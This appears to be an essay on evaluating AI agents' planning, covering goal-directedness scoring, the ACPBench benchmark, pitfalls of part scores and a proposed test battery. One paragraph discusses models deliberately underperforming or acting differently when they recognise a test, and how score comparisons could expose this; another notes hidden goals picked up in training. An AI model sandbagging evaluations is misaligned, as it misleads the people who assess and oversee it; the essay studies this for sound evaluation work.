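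For example, a model might have to find the tallest of several blocks from imprecise measurements. In a subtask, it measures a block several times and averages the results correctly. In the full task, it measures each block once and guesses. A simple way to score this is

goal-directedness = (actual score − score from guessing) / (predicted score − score from guessing)

If guessing scores 20, the subtasks predict 80 and the model gets 65, the result is 45/60, or 0.75.

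Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Their goal-directedness scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their ordinary task scores, so the measure seems to capture something that a single success rate misses.

But a model could also fall short because the full task is harder to keep track of. It may plan to measure a block again but lose its earlier results among everything else in its context. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder had only a moderate effect, which suggests that lack of effort may not explain the whole shortfall. Researchers could test whether tracking is the problem by having software list the measurements during the full task. If the shortfall disappeared, the cause would be difficulty keeping track of information rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

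### Asking separate questions about a plan

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) tests judgments about plans without asking a model to produce a whole plan. It draws on 13 kinds of planning problem, such as stacking blocks. Because these problems have formal descriptions, software can generate questions with provably correct answers. There are seven types:

- Which actions are possible now?
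- What will be true after a certain action?
- Can a certain fact ever become true?
- Can a certain action ever become possible?
- Does this plan work?
- Is a step in this plan unnecessary?
- What must become true at some point in every successful plan?

In the earlier example, block C sits on block A, and A has to end up on B, so any successful plan must clear A at some point. A model might correctly predict the result of each move but fail to identify this step as necessary, which would suggest that its problem is with searching ahead and not with its world model.

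*ACPBench* tested 22 language models and OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, and found large gaps in their abilities. The o1 models did much better than the others on multiple-choice questions but not notably better on true-or-false ones. The format of a question can therefore change the result even when the skill is the same. A later version, *ACPBench Hard* (2025), has models write their own answers. No model was best at every type of question, and with a few exceptions the scores were below 65 percent. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so the differences between types of question are more informative than the scores.

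The benchmark covers only part of planning. Predicting the effect of an action tests the world model, and several other questions require some search. But no question requires judging which of two working plans is better, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can maintain a goal, carry out a long plan or notice an unexpected failure.

### Why part scores can mislead

Even accurate scores for each part may not predict how often a system completes a whole task, because that also depends on whether the parts fail on the same tasks. Suppose a task needs all six parts, and each works 95 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the system will complete 74 percent of tasks. If they always fail on the same tasks, it will complete 95 percent, and if they never fail together, only 70 percent.

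How well one part of planning works can also depend on the other parts. MuZero's value estimates worked well with its usual search and badly with another, so a separate score for evaluation would depend on the search used to test it. A test meant to measure one part may also involve others. For example, a model that gives the wrong result for an action may have predicted badly or misread the current state.

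Some models may do badly on purpose or behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, though that doesn't show it hid any abilities. Comparing scores can expose some inconsistencies. If a model carries out only 40 percent of the correct plans it is given but completes 60 percent of whole tasks that require similar plans, one of the results is misleading. This comparison would miss a model that underperformed consistently on both measures.

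These objections also apply to a single score. But unlike the part scores, an overall success rate reflects how the parts interact, so researchers would need to keep both.

### Which parts researchers can measure

Researchers already have at least one test for each part of planning, at least on artificial tasks. The tests of execution are the soundest, because researchers can supply the whole plan and check every step. Tests of goal maintenance cover only assigned goals.

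The main gaps in measuring planning are in open-ended work and in predicting how people will respond. No complete list of good options exists for a research project, and no simulator can reliably show how a company's staff would respond to a deception. The ability to evaluate plans is hard to test when experts disagree about which plan is better. Testers also can't check whether a model maintains a goal it picked up in training if nobody knows about that goal.

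METR's task, in which models design new AI tests, is a step towards measuring open-ended planning, but a model could produce a poor design because it failed to think of a good idea or because it failed to recognise one. Researchers could separate these explanations by having models rank designs that people wrote. If a model that designs poor tests ranked them as METR's staff did, it would probably have trouble generating options.

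### A minimal battery

A basic set of tests could use simulated tasks in which software always knows the true state. Each task would include a side task and one surprise, such as a locked door, so that goal maintenance and monitoring mattered. The researchers would then supply one part at a time:

| Part | What the researchers supply | What they must leave out |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The simulator's answers to questions about possible actions | Suggestions about which actions to consider |
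| Option generation | A shuffled list of plans, some of them good | Any sign of which plans are good |
| Evaluation | Scores for complete plans that the agent proposes | New plans |
| Goal maintenance | The original goal, repeated at each step | Explanations that make the goal clearer |
| Execution | Software that carries out the agent's plan and reports the current state | Automatic repairs |
| Monitoring | An alarm when a step fails | Advice on how to recover |

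Padding should keep every version about the same length, so that a longer context doesn't hide the benefit of the help.

Supplying one part at a time can understate a weakness if the agent has several. Suppose an agent predicts well enough on 20 percent of tasks and notices the surprise on 20 percent. If it needs both and they are independent, it completes 4 percent of tasks. Help with either one raises this only to 20 percent, while help with both raises it to 100. The battery should therefore also include versions that supply every part except one, so that the score directly measures how well the agent does the remaining part.

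This makes 14 versions: one without help, six with one part supplied, six with all but one supplied, and one with everything supplied. The last version is a check on the battery. If an agent still fails often with all six parts supplied, the tasks must require something those parts don't cover.

Researchers can also remove a resource, such as an agent's notes or the results of software tests, to see how much the agent relies on it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Because the tasks differed from METR's, comparing this result with METR's horizons wouldn't show how much written reasoning contributes. A better comparison would give Astra the same tasks with and without written reasoning. Even then, written reasoning can help with prediction, search and keeping track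 of the state, so removing it wouldn't isolate any one of them.

The full battery would be fairly expensive to run, because reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two versions would take about 400 independent runs of each, or 5,600 per agent. METR's standard evaluation uses about 1,000. The battery would also need several hundred different tasks, because agents often get the same result each time they repeat a task. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs gave the same result in 83 percent of the combinations of model and task.
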